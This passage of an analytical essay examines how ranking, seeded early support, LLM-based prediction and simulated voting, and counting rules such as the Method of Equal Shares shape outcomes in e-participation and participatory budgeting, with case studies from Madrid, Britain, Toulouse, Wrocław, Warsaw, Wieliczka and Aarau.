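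Popularity did much better in a second study. In *Recommendation Fairness in e-Participation* (2024), Alonso-Cortés, Cantador and Bellogín tested similar methods on 19,042 proposals from four yearly campaigns between 2015 and 2019. A list of the 50 proposals with the most commenters contained 22% of the proposals on which users had left comments that the researchers withheld for testing, against 6% for a list based on similar users and 1% for a random list. Popularity probably did better than in the first study partly because the researchers tested each campaign separately, so the popular list no longer mixed proposals from different years.

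Alonso-Cortés and colleagues call the result a strong popularity bias, meaning that the data are skewed towards whatever is already popular. They suspect the website causes it. Residents' votes move a proposal towards the top of the page, where more people see it, and some of them vote or comment in turn.

### Who loses from popularity

The same team asked whose concerns each method would show. With a political scientist, they drew up keywords for 32 groups and issues and used them to sort the proposals into three categories. "Minority" covers 16 vulnerable groups, such as people with disabilities, immigrants and homeless people. "NIMBY" ("not in my back yard") covers 16 sources of local complaint, such as noise, rubbish and street drinking. "Other" covers the rest, more than 80% of the proposals in the test.

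Their fairness measure compares what a method does with a target. They add up a method's correct suggestions, giving more credit to those near the top of a list, and work out what share of the credit each category gets. Then they choose a division that somebody might consider fair and calculate how far the method is from it:

*score = −½ × (sum over the categories of target share² ÷ actual share − 1)*

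A perfect match scores 0, and the score falls as the match gets worse. It falls fastest when a category with a large target gets very little, because the formula divides by the actual share.

The researchers used five targets, since people disagree about what is fair. One gives each category a third. Another copies the mix of proposals in the test data, on the view that software should not push people towards subjects they have not chosen. The other three favour minority proposals, NIMBY proposals or both. The choice of target can reverse the results. Ranking by number of commenters was the worst method against the target that favours minority proposals and the best against the one that favours NIMBY proposals, perhaps because arguments over noise and rubbish attract many comments.

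The next table uses the target that reserves 80% for minority proposals. The last column shows the minority share, calculated from the formula. These shares are approximate because the researchers averaged their scores over the four campaigns.

| Method | Hidden comments found | Score | Minority share this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people commenting | 22% | −10.2 | about 3% |
| Most comments | 20% | −4.7 | about 6% |
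| Similar users | 6% | −3.9 | about 7% |
| Random | 1% | −3.8 | about 8% |
| Similar proposals, judged partly by location | 4% | −3.0 | about 9% |

Minority proposals made up between 4% and 8% of the test data, depending on the campaign. Ranking by the number of people commenting gave them about half their share, while ranking by the number of comments gave them roughly their full share. A small group that discusses its proposal at length ranks well by comments but poorly by commenters. Madrid's support button counts people, so the page order probably resembles the ranking by commenters.

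In *Analyzing fairness of recommendations in e-participatory budgeting*, a short summary of the work, Alonso-Cortés, Cantador and Bellogín conclude that methods using location are good candidates for fairer lists. The gain is small, though. The best of these methods gave minority proposals a share of about 9%, compared with about 8% in a random list, and it found far fewer of the hidden comments than popularity did. The "minority" category is also rough. Nearly half of its proposals, 709 of 1,549, are about children, and a request for a better playground is not obviously a cause that the majority ignores.

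All these tests were offline, so the software worked on old data and no resident saw its suggestions. Such tests reward a method for guessing what people did under the old page order. If nobody commented on a proposal in 2016 because it was too far down the list to be found, a method that suggests it now gets no credit, even if hundreds of people would have liked it. Popularity may have scored well in 2024 mostly because the site had already been showing people the popular proposals. Cantador and colleagues said that only a study with real users could establish what their methods would do.

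### A natural experiment on the British petition site

Madrid's data cannot show whether a high place on the page brings support or good proposals simply rise. Finding out requires changing what the page shows and measuring the effect on signatures. The British government made such a change in March 2012, though not as an experiment, when it added a box to its petition site's homepage showing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. Hale, John and colleagues had been recording the signatures on every petition each hour since the site opened in August 2011, so in *How digital design shapes political participation* (2018) they could compare the months before and after the change.

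After the box appeared, signatures became more concentrated on a few petitions, but their total did not rise. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition has the same number of signatures and close to 1 when a single petition has nearly all of them, averaged 0.85 in the three months before the change and 0.92 in the three months after. The daily total fell from about 11,800 to 7,300, though the box was probably not to blame, because interest had been declining since the launch. Fourteen petitions passed 100,000 signatures, the number required for a parliamentary debate, compared with three before. Some of that increase may only reflect time, because petitions stayed open for a year and the site was less than eight months old when the box appeared.

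Hale and colleagues also compared petitions in neighbouring places within the box. Petitions reach first place by doing well, so the researchers subtracted each petition's average hourly signatures over the previous 18 hours. After this correction, the petition in first place gained between 4 and 11 more signatures an hour than the one in second. Third place beat fourth by between 0.2 and 2 signatures an hour. No other neighbouring places differed detectably, including sixth, which everyone could see, and seventh, which appeared only after a click. The researchers suspect the layout explains this pattern, since the box had two columns and people tend to skim down the left side of a page.

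Most visitors arrived through a link to a particular petition, often on Facebook, and only 3.5% of visits began on the homepage. But the researchers estimate that about 40% of visits in which people did something on the site passed through the homepage. They calculate that if every visit by these "aimless petitioners", who came without a petition in mind, had led to a signature for one of the top few petitions, the Gini coefficient would have risen by 0.06. It rose by 0.07, and they take the close match as evidence that the box influenced almost everyone who saw it. But a rise above the theoretical maximum suggests that something else also contributed, such as the fall in new petitions, or that the visitor figures, which come from a later period, are slightly off. The study also had no comparison site without a box. These problems are less able to explain the gap between first and second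 place.

The box changed which petitions people signed but did not attract more people, the opposite of what the officials who designed it had expected. The government's digital service had a tool for randomly showing visitors different versions of a page, which would have revealed the effect within days, but nobody used it for this change.

*Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) modelled how quickly petitions lose their power to reach new people. That power fell to 0.1% within ten hours in Britain and within thirty in the United States, and a petition's fate was virtually settled after a day or two. Nobody appears to have tested whether Madrid is similar. If it is, a proposal's place on the page in the first few days matters much more than the twelve months it has to collect support.

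### Early support handed out at random

An early lead can come from luck or from having many friends online at the time. To test how much such a lead matters, the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave one to randomly chosen people and projects on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the design, and the press release *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014) gives the main results.

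| Website | What the researchers gave at random | Measure of later success | With the gift | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation to 100 of 200 new projects | Got a further donation | 70% | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A "very helpful" rating | Rated very helpful within two weeks | 90% | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award to some of its most productive editors | Got another award within five months | 40% | 31% |
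| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions | Got a further signature | 66% | 52% |

In a second Kickstarter test, four donations helped little more than one. Of the projects that received nothing, 32% later found a donor, compared with 74% of those that received one donation and 87% of those that received four, and the difference between one and four was not statistically significant. Anyone who wants to rig such a site would therefore get most of the benefit from the first fake supporter, and adding more would have a limited effect.

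The petition result is the closest to Decide Madrid, and it is the weakest. Petitions with the gift gained 2.32 further signatures on average and those without it 1.74, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) therefore ran a larger experiment, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*. They posted 400 petitions on Change.org asking American states to tax the rich, and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from students and staff who agreed with it. Excluding people who signed more than one of the petitions (one person signed 321), petitions that started with 5 signatures gained 0.47 more on average and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 early ones.

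The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the British finding. Van de Rijt and colleagues measured only whether people are more willing to sign a petition when they see that others have. They kept signature counts well below the level that would have put their petitions on Change.org's homepage or its list of popular petitions. The British box, by contrast, changed which petitions people came across. Together, the studies suggest that a proposal gains much more from a prominent position than from a high signature count beside it. Counts may matter more when they are very large. Hale (2017), in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, summarises an experiment in which telling people how many others had taken part had the strongest effect when the number was above a million, far more than any count on Decide Madrid.

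### Attempts to help

Noveck and colleagues recommend language software that points residents to an existing proposal when they start writing a similar one. In 2021 two residents separately asked for stricter fines for owners who do not clean up after their dogs, and each proposal got just over 1,000 supporters. The example shows how duplicate proposals can split support, but merging these two would have produced only about 2,000 supporters, or 7% of what they needed.

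Merging could still help proposals with more support, and it would shorten the list. The recommendation is based on tools used elsewhere, and nobody had tried it on Madrid's proposals. One of the tools comes from the Belgian company CitizenLab, and the evaluation discloses that Noveck is an unpaid member of its board. Merging would also give a new advantage to whoever posts first, because later residents would have to sign up to that person's wording. The GovLab suggests that two residents who want more parking in different parts of Madrid might join forces to ask for more parking across the city. But a resident may care a great deal about parking on their own street and not at all about parking elsewhere.

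The other approach is to recommend proposals. Iceland's Citizens Foundation runs Better Reykjavik, one of the sites that Madrid's founders studied. In 2013 the foundation started building Active Citizen, a recommender meant to suggest relevant issues to people and notify them of chances to take part. It insisted that such software must not manipulate the feed, which is a sensible aim but hard to define. If the software notifies cyclists about a proposed bike lane but not the bus passengers who would lose road space, it affects the result even if nobody intended to manipulate it. Citizens Foundation's *Active Citizen* (2024) describes how the project grew into Policy Synth, a set of AI agents that research policy options, but gives no figures on whether the recommendations changed who took part or which ideas won support.

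Decide Madrid's 2021 trial of personalized suggestions reduced overload for readers, but it did not necessarily give proposals that few people had seen a better chance.

### Whose values the order carries

X's feed ranks posts by the reactions it predicts. Ordering a page by support is simpler and easier to defend, because each verified resident counts once and anyone can check the numbers. Organisations may post proposals but cannot vote for them. Ranking by support is neutral in procedure, and probably in aim, but it assumes that an idea deserves more attention because it already has some, and the people who give it that early attention don't represent the whole city. According to Noveck and colleagues, people aged 65 or over make up 23% of Madrid's population but 12% of those who submit proposals, and only about 6% of submitters are 30 or younger. These figures exclude the third of registered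 users who did not give their age or sex. An association that can bring 200 members to the site on the first morning also has an advantage, without breaking any rule.

The people who ran the site chose the order. Pina and colleagues report that the city's regulation on participation dates from 2004 and does not specifically mention online participation, so Decide Madrid exists because of political will, and the city's governing body decides its procedures. The council's own developers maintain its version of the software. A resident whose proposal failed could complain that the site required too much support, but would have had difficulty noticing that the sorting had contributed. CONSUL is free for anyone to copy, so other cities may have adopted Madrid's defaults without discussing them.

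Changing the order would not have been an easy fix. When 17 proposals arrived every day, a list with the newest first would have pushed each one out of sight within a day or two. A random order would have given every proposal the same chance of being seen, but spreading support evenly would have left them all far short of the 1% threshold. In 2020 there were about 27 clicks of support for each new proposal, and each needed more than 28,000. With a threshold that high, proposals can pass only if the page concentrates support on a few of them, as the British box appears to have done. A city that wants a fairer order therefore has to lower the threshold as well, or give each new proposal a few days near the top before support starts to count. Some cities shorten the list before the public votes, but then whoever shortens it decides which proposals people can vote on.

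When The GovLab published its evaluation in March 2022, the proposals section was still open with the 1% rule in place, and Noveck and colleagues advised the council to redesign or abolish it. Participation in that section had already fallen from more than 5,200 people in 2016 to fewer than 600 in 2020. Meanwhile, participation in consultations that the city starts, on subjects such as taxi rules, rose from fewer than 400 people in 2019 to more than 21,000 in 2021. Residents are more likely to get an answer through a consultation and don't have to compete for a place on the page, but the city hall chooses the question.

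## Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw: predicting winners to shorten the list

In participatory budgeting, committee members and city staff usually shorten the list before the vote by merging duplicates and dropping unworkable ideas. In *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) say that in most cities this stage is obscure and poorly documented, and the committees have no clearly defined aims. They propose that software first rank the submissions by how many votes each is likely to get. They tested this on past ballots from Toulouse in France and Wrocław and Warsaw in Poland.

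### The cut before the vote

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents submitted more than 1,300 ideas in the autumn of 2024 for spending $1 million of the city's budget. Over the winter, more than 70 volunteers, called delegates, reviewed them with city staff. According to the City of Cambridge (2025), they judged each project's "need, impact, and feasibility" and ended up with 20 proposals. The delegates merged and developed ideas as well as dropping them, so some ideas became parts of others. Even so, about 70 people decided which 20 proposals more than 10,000 voters could choose from, and their criteria left them a lot of discretion. A ramp that 30 wheelchair users badly need may have less impact than a basketball court that 3,000 people would use, and the city's announcement doesn't give a weight to either need or impact.

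The City of Cambridge (2026) reports a similar cut in the next cycle. Other cities put more on the ballot. The Paris figures below come from Ville de Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025). The Toulouse figures come from Mairie de Toulouse's *1.600 idées déposées dans les quartiers* (2021) and *Mes idées pour mon quartier* (2022), and from Zambrano and colleagues.

| Campaign | Ideas submitted | On the ballot | Winners |
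|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2024–25 | more than 1,300 | 20 | 7 |
| Cambridge, 2025–26 | more than 1,100 | 20 | 9 |
| Toulouse, 2021–22 | more than 1,600 | 200 | 83 |
| Paris, 2025 | 2,079 | 261 | 104 |

In all four campaigns, between 35% and 45% of the projects on the ballot won. Most unsuccessful ideas dropped out before the vote. In Toulouse, about 1,400 did so and only 117 lost in the vote.

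Residents do not always learn why their projects were excluded. Radio Kraków reported that in one year Kraków put 593 of more than a thousand projects to the vote. Natalia Nazim, who has submitted projects for years, complained that the city gave no reasons for many of its refusals. Warsaw is more generous to residents whose projects are excluded, with a separate stage for appeals between the assessment of projects and the vote.

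### Learning from earlier ballots

Many cities repeat participatory budgeting every year or two and publish the results. Zambrano and colleagues took nine such campaigns from Pabulib, a public library of participatory budgeting records. For each project they had the title, category, estimated cost, number of votes and usually the district. They left out all information about individual voters.

They trained a model on one campaign and had it estimate the votes for each project in the city's next one. In Toulouse, for example, they used the 200 projects and 4,532 voters of 2022 to predict the results for the 183 projects of 2024. They sorted the projects by predicted votes and compared this ranking with the real one. They did this for one campaign in Toulouse, two in Wrocław and three in Warsaw.

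Some of their models were conventional statistical ones, which learn how a project's cost, category and title relate to its share of the vote. The others were two ready-made language models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3, which estimated one project's votes at a time. Each request included either nothing about the previous campaign, the whole list of its projects with their votes, or only the projects most like the new one. In the last version, which used a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, software picked out the most similar fifth of the old projects, plus the three most similar from the same district, and added them to the request.

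In Wrocław's 2017 campaign, a project for ping-pong tables and volleyball courts received 3,974 votes, and one for bus stops covered in climbing plants received 943. If a resident had proposed outdoor chess tables and a badminton court the following year, the software would probably have retrieved the ping-pong project, which would have supported a high estimate from the language model.

The researchers used two measures of success. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of project pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means an exact reversal. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets, such as the predicted and the real top 20, by dividing the number of projects in both by the number in at least one. If the two top-20 lists share ten projects,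 the index is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

### How close the predictions came

Before trying any of this, Zambrano and colleagues gave both language models the list and asked for the most popular 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of projects, as a busy official might do with a chatbot. The answers were close to random, as measured by the Jaccard index. Adding the previous campaign's results made them worse, partly because the models then invented more of their answers.

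Estimating the votes project by project worked better. The table gives Kendall's tau for the main variants, using project titles but not descriptions.

| Method | Toulouse 2024 | Wrocław 2017 | Wrocław 2018 | Warsaw 2022 | Warsaw 2023 | Warsaw 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best statistical model without titles | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Best statistical model with titles | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
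| Mistral, no past results | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, all past projects | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Mistral, similar past projects | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o mini, similar past projects | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

With similar past projects, tau ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, meaning the models put between 67% and 78% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Residents' tastes therefore seem fairly stable from one campaign to the next. Much of this stability comes from plain facts about the projects, since a statistical model that ignored the titles reached a tau of 0.37 in two of the Warsaw campaigns.

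The Warsaw results may look better than they should. Mistral did well there even without past results, which it did not do in the other cities. The researchers tested whether the language models had seen the projects in training by asking them to complete project descriptions and name costs and districts. The models failed, but the test covered only projects from Toulouse and Wrocław. Mistral may be good at predicting what Warsaw's residents generally like, or it may have learned from web pages that reported the results.

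The researchers had full project descriptions for Toulouse and Wrocław. Adding them raised Mistral's tau from 0.39 to 0.46 in Toulouse but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.33 in Wrocław.

Even when a predicted ranking gets most pairs right, a mistake near the cut-off can remove a project that would have won. Zambrano and colleagues therefore also looked for the lowest-ranked actual winner in each predicted ranking. In the Toulouse ranking with a tau of 0.46, it was 149th of 183. A shortlist long enough to include all 72 winners would have left out only 34 projects.

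That figure may be unreliable, because others in the same set do not fit the definition. The researchers give 131.5 as the position for random rankings in Toulouse, but if 72 winners are scattered at random among 183 projects, the last one should come at about 181. One of the Wrocław rankings has its last winner in fourth place, although five projects won. Some of the numbers may instead show where the money ran out when the researchers funded projects in the predicted order. Their conclusion, that a shortlist with every winner might be almost as long as the full list, is still plausible, because the shortlist would have to reach the lowest-ranked of the 72 winners, and this model put more than a quarter of all pairs in the wrong order.

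The researchers designed the method to shorten full lists of submissions, but cities had not published complete lists, so they tested it on projects that a committee had already chosen. Nobody knows how the models would do with the 1,600 ideas that Toulouse received. The researchers suggest using the predictions to decide which proposals go to a feasibility study first, but the models use each project's estimated cost. In Cambridge, delegates and staff work out costs while developing the proposals, so those estimates would not exist yet.

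### Whose preferences the ranking repeats

The method ranks a project highly if it resembles projects that did well before. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that this reinforces a status quo bias, favouring whatever a city already tends to choose. In their example, a project that the city funded last time would score very well, although there is no reason to build it twice.

Past votes also reflect only the preferences of the people who voted. If parents in one district of Toulouse did not hear about the 2022 vote, the record would show little support for the playgrounds they wanted. A model trained on that record would predict low support for the next playground proposal. If the city then kept the proposal off the ballot, the parents could not correct the record even if they all voted. On Decide Madrid, an unpopular proposal sank down the page, but residents could still find it and support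 it.

Expensive projects tend to receive more votes, and a model learns this. The Wrocław sports courts, which cost 1,000,000 złoty, got about four times as many votes as the green bus stops, which cost 200,000. Most cities fund projects in order of votes, which already favours expensive ones. Zambrano and colleagues have early evidence that steering their statistical models towards cost makes the predictions more accurate. A better predictor might therefore disadvantage cheap projects more.

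Proposers could also tailor their descriptions to the predictor. Someone who wants a community garden could study last year's results, notice that sport did well, and describe gardening as outdoor exercise. The researchers did not test how their models respond to such tailoring, but they warn that it could make the predictions less accurate over time and the proposals more alike. Tailoring would probably also help associations with the staff to study past campaigns.

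Zambrano and colleagues answer some of these worries by giving the software a limited role. Its ranking would be one factor among several, alongside fairness and diversity, and people would review the result. They also argue that a fully documented method may be more transparent than a committee of volunteers with loosely specified objectives. This is a reasonable reply to the Kraków complaint, because anyone with the data and some technical skill could rerun a published method but could not reproduce a committee's discussion.

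But rerunning a calculation does not explain it. The researchers' standard prompt told the language model to give its estimate first and then its reasoning in five to eight points, so a resident who read those points would be reading a justification written after the number. A delegate's reasons can also be poor, but a resident can argue with them. Warsaw's appeals stage would be hard to run on predictions, because the only relevant argument would be that the project would get more votes than the model estimated, and settling that would require holding the vote. A city could at least measure how often the model wrongly ranks projects low by adding a few randomly chosen low-ranked projects to the ballot and counting how many won.

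### Having the model choose the projects

In *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, Damle and Faltings (2025) went further and had language models pick the winners. They used 24 budgeting exercises that other researchers had run with paid online participants. Each had 10 or 20 projects, about 75 voters and a budget of $400,000 or $500,000. In one version, Damle and Faltings withheld the votes and gave the model only the list of projects and each voter's age, sex and education. The model had to infer what these people wanted and spend the budget accordingly.

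They scored each selection by how much the real voters valued the chosen projects, compared with those selected by a standard algorithm that used the actual votes. The models averaged 0.68 without the votes and 0.67 with them. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that language models can infer a community's preferences. It could equally mean that the models used the votes poorly. In one exercise, LLaMA-3.1-70B stopped after spending $137,000 of its $500,000. In another answer, it calculated that its five chosen projects exceeded the budget, wrote that it would keep only three, and submitted all five. Without the votes, 28% of the answers were invalid because they had the wrong format or broke a rule such as the budget.

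Damle and Faltings also checked how well the models could identify the most popular three quarters of the projects. The overlap between the models' picks and the actual top three quarters was 0.49 to 0.73. If that score is the share of projects in common, random picks would score about 0.75. The models did beat chance on the top quarter, scoring 0.31 to 0.47 against an expected 0.25.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes with budgets. But they would still have only each voter's age, sex and education to go on, so they could not distinguish between two 40-year-old women with degrees who want opposite things. Zambrano and colleagues think organisers and residents might find it hard to accept such a tool as legitimate, since a city could use it to run a budget without asking anyone to vote.

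### Simulated voters

Other researchers keep the ballot but have language models fill it in. For *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) asked 180 students to vote online on 24 projects for Zurich, with most choosing five. They then had two language models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, cast 180 votes of their own. The tau between GPT-4's overall ranking and the students' was 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers gave each simulated voter a profile based on one student's survey answers, such as a preference for transport projects. For LLaMA-2, tau was −0.04 without profiles and 0.12 with them.

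Individual ballots matched much less well. Even with profiles, GPT-4 typically agreed with the student on about two projects out of five. The votes also changed with how the list was presented. Reversing its order reshuffled LLaMA-2's results, and reversing the project numbers moved up some of the projects that GPT-4 had ranked lowest. The simulated voters gave convincing reasons for their choices in every case, so the problem showed only in the totals. The researchers had no data on whether order affected the students' votes too.

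The profiles also made GPT-4's voters more self-interested than the people they imitated. The students typically gave nearly half their votes to their own district and their favourite type of project, and many of the rest to projects with no obvious benefit to them. GPT-4's voters kept more closely to the interests in their profiles. Yang and colleagues conclude that the biases and lack of variety in such votes need critical evaluation before anyone uses the votes in real decisions.

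Choices between two options are easier to predict. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) studied 267 Brazilians who had compared pairs of proposals from the programmes of the 2022 presidential candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They trained six language models on half the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political views. The best model was right 77% of the time and the next three about 70%. In most comparisons, the models predicted better than simply assuming that people always prefer their own candidate's proposals.

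All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change the prediction, and in some cases the answers were consistent less than 70% of the time. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) repeats the study's conclusion that language models are not ready for full use in such systems.

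Real participatory budgets offer many more options, so individual votes are much harder to predict. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters. The match with real individual choices averaged 84.5% for American national elections, but only 5.7% for a 2023 budget vote in Aarau, Switzerland. The overall results matched far better, because many individual errors cancel out.

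The simulated results matched the real ones much more closely under proportional rules, such as the Method of Equal Shares, than under a rule that funds projects in order of votes. Majumdar and colleagues explain that cheap projects need little support to win under Equal Shares, so they tend to win whoever votes. This makes the rule robust, but it also makes a good match weak evidence that the simulated voters resemble the real ones.

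### Whether a prediction can stand in for a vote

The best argument for simulated voters is that few real people vote. In Toulouse, 7,260 people voted in 2024 on how to spend €8 million. If non-voters differ from voters, a rough estimate of their wishes might be fairer than ignoring them. Gudiño and colleagues found that predictions can help a small sample better reflect the preferences of a whole group. The choices of about 13 participants (5%) accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%.

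Majumdar and colleagues tested the idea on the Aarau vote. They removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain, for example because they had little interest in politics, and replaced them with simulated ones. This restored some of the winning projects that had lost when the ballots were removed. Simulating likely abstainers restored more of the original result than simulating people picked at random. But these people had in fact voted and filled in surveys about their views, and the simulation relied on those surveys. Someone who ignores a city's budget vote is unlikely to have answered its survey. Majumdar and colleagues say they do not advocate using AI as a substitute for people who choose not to vote.

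The method of Zambrano and colleagues also depends on real votes, because it uses the last campaign's ballots to predict the next one. If a city replaced the vote with a prediction, it would have no new ballots, and after a few years its model would reflect the preferences of people who had since moved away or changed their minds. Campaigning would become pointless too, because a group that persuades its neighbours to back a night bus can win a vote but can't change a forecast based on votes from two years ago.

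Even if a model is very accurate, supporters of a project that it estimates would have lost by 400 votes to 700 have to trust the estimate, because only a vote could show that it was wrong. If the project had lost an actual vote, they could have asked for a recount.

A ranking that only sets the order in which staff read proposals is much less of a threat, provided they read all of them. In a city like Cambridge, with more than a thousand ideas for 20 places on the ballot, the order determines which ideas go unread if staff run out of time.

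## Wieliczka and Aarau: how the counting rule picks the winners

Most cities use the same simple rule to count the votes. In 2023 Wieliczka, a town near Kraków in Poland, and Aarau, a Swiss town of about 22,000 people, tried a different one, the Method of Equal Shares. In both towns, some popular projects that would have won under the usual rule lost, and others won instead.

### Two ways to count the same ballots

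Under the usual rule, called the greedy rule, the city goes down the list of projects from most votes to fewest, funds each one it can still afford and skips the rest. A project gets no extra credit if its supporters have won nothing else.

Equal Shares treats the budget as money that belongs to the voters in equal parts, and spends it in rounds:

1. Give every voter an equal share of the budget. The share exists only in the calculation, and nobody receives real money.
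2. Drop every project whose supporters don't have enough left between them to pay for it.
3. Split the cost of each remaining project as equally as possible among its supporters, and fund the one that costs them least per head.
4. Take the payments out of the supporters' shares and go back to step 2. Stop when no projects remain.

Supporters who cannot afford an equal share pay whatever they have left, and the others cover the rest. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, on a website about the rule, gives the example of a €50 project with five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each, and the other three pay €13.33 each.

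Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and ten voters. Six live in the north and approve N1 (which costs 30), N2 (30) and N3 (40). Four live in the south and approve only S (40). The greedy rule funds N1, N2 and N3, which have six votes each, and leaves nothing for S. Under Equal Shares, every voter starts with 10, and the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Project funded | Each supporter pays | Each northern voter has left | Each southern voter has left |
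|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | N2 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | S | 10 | 0 | 0 |

N3 drops out because its supporters have no money left. The north, with 60% of the voters, has decided how to spend 60, and the south, with 40%, has decided how to spend 40. This is proportionality, the requirement that a group of voters control a share of the budget that matches its size. According to *Mathematical guarantees*, on the same website, Equal Shares also guarantees that a project costing 5% of the budget wins if at least 5% of voters vote for it and for nothing else.

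The greedy result does better on total satisfaction, if each funded project that a voter approved counts as one unit. It produces 18 units (three for each of six people), while Equal Shares produces 16 (two for each of six people and one for each of four). *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (Thach, Sha and Chan, 2026) cites general proofs that a rule that aims for the highest total can be far from fair, and that a fair rule can fall far short of that total.

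Counting every project as one unit is also a choice. Some versions of Equal Shares assume that a project that costs twice as much gives its supporters twice the satisfaction. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) uses this assumption, and so in effect did Wieliczka. The price per unit of satisfaction then depends only on how many people share the cost, so the project with the most votes goes first, as long as its supporters can pay. In the example, N1, N2 and N3 would tie. If a random draw put N3 first, each northern voter would pay 6.67 and have 3.33 left, 20 in total, which is too little for N1 or N2. The south would still get S, but the north would get one project instead of two, and 20 would remain unspent.

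### Wieliczka

In April 2023 Wieliczka used Equal Shares to spend 1 million złoty (about €220,000) on environmental projects. Residents could approve as many of the 64 projects as they liked. A total of 6,586 people voted, and 30 projects won. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), by the researchers behind Equal Shares, compares this result with what the greedy rule would have produced from the same ballots.

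| | Equal Shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got nothing they had voted for | 18% | 28% |
| Funded projects per voter, among those the voter had approved | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The greedy rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without a project. Equal Shares dropped four projects that the greedy rule would have funded, with 1,453 votes between them, and used the money for eleven others with 2,414 votes.

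Satisfaction fell in the ten-voter example but rose under Equal Shares in Wieliczka, because the greedy rule ignores cost and can use up the budget on a few expensive projects. The gain depends on measuring satisfaction by the number of funded projects a voter supported. The four dropped projects had about 363 votes each, and the eleven that replaced them had about 219. Since the two sets cost roughly the same, the average złoty probably went to a project with fewer supporters under Equal Shares. If satisfaction is measured by the money spent on projects a voter supported, the greedy rule probably does better.

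The comparison also assumes that people would have proposed and voted for the same things under either rule. Residents who knew that the projects with the most votes would win might have campaigned for fewer, larger ones.

### Aarau

Aarau ran its first participatory budget in 2023, with 50,000 Swiss francs to spend. Residents submitted 161 ideas. After city staff checked them and some proposers merged or withdrew theirs, 33 went to the vote. Each voter distributed ten points over at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the greedy rule would have funded seven.

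About 1,700 people voted, far fewer than the 5,000 the city had hoped for, according to its final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025). Anyone with a Swiss social security number could take part, and only 1,330 of the voters lived in Aarau, about 6% of its population.

The best-known loser was "Wild bees' paradise". A third of voters gave it points, making it the third most popular project, but it would have cost 20,000 francs, or 40% of the budget. The eleven cheapest winners together cost 17,800 francs. The winners included a remembrance walk for 500 francs, boules for 2,800 and summer film nights at the swimming pool for 10,000.

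The outer districts gained most. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, Equal Shares funded projects in every district, while the greedy rule would have chosen only projects in the centre or for the whole city. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) counts five districts that got more projects than they would have under the greedy rule and none that got fewer. Among project themes, health and sport gained.

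The number of winners overstates what residents got, though, since the proposers had to carry out the projects themselves. By the end of 2024 they had finished nine of the 17, the city had given more time to five others, and three had failed, including one for public bicycle pumps.

### What voters made of the rule

Pournaras and colleagues helped design the Aarau process and surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred Equal Shares to the greedy rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it the fairer of the two rose from 45% to 89%. Even the supporters of the bee project preferred Equal Shares. People changed their minds mainly because of what the rule funded, and a detailed explanation of how it works added only about five percentage points.

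Most people accepted the overall result, but their other answers were less positive. Only 53% of voters said they understood how Equal Shares calculates the winners, and 41% found it fair that popular projects are harder to fund under it. When the city asked whether to keep the rule for future votes, the average answer was 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Pournaras and colleagues also found that people who moved towards Equal Shares tended to be altruistic and willing to compromise, while those who moved towards the greedy rule tended to be mistrustful, dissatisfied and self-interested. The researchers associate the second group with "democratic backsliding", which seems unfair. People in this group were also more likely to have backed the bee project and to have got little from the result, and it isn't undemocratic to think that the third most popular of 33 projects should win.

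### Where the rule spread, and tests on past votes

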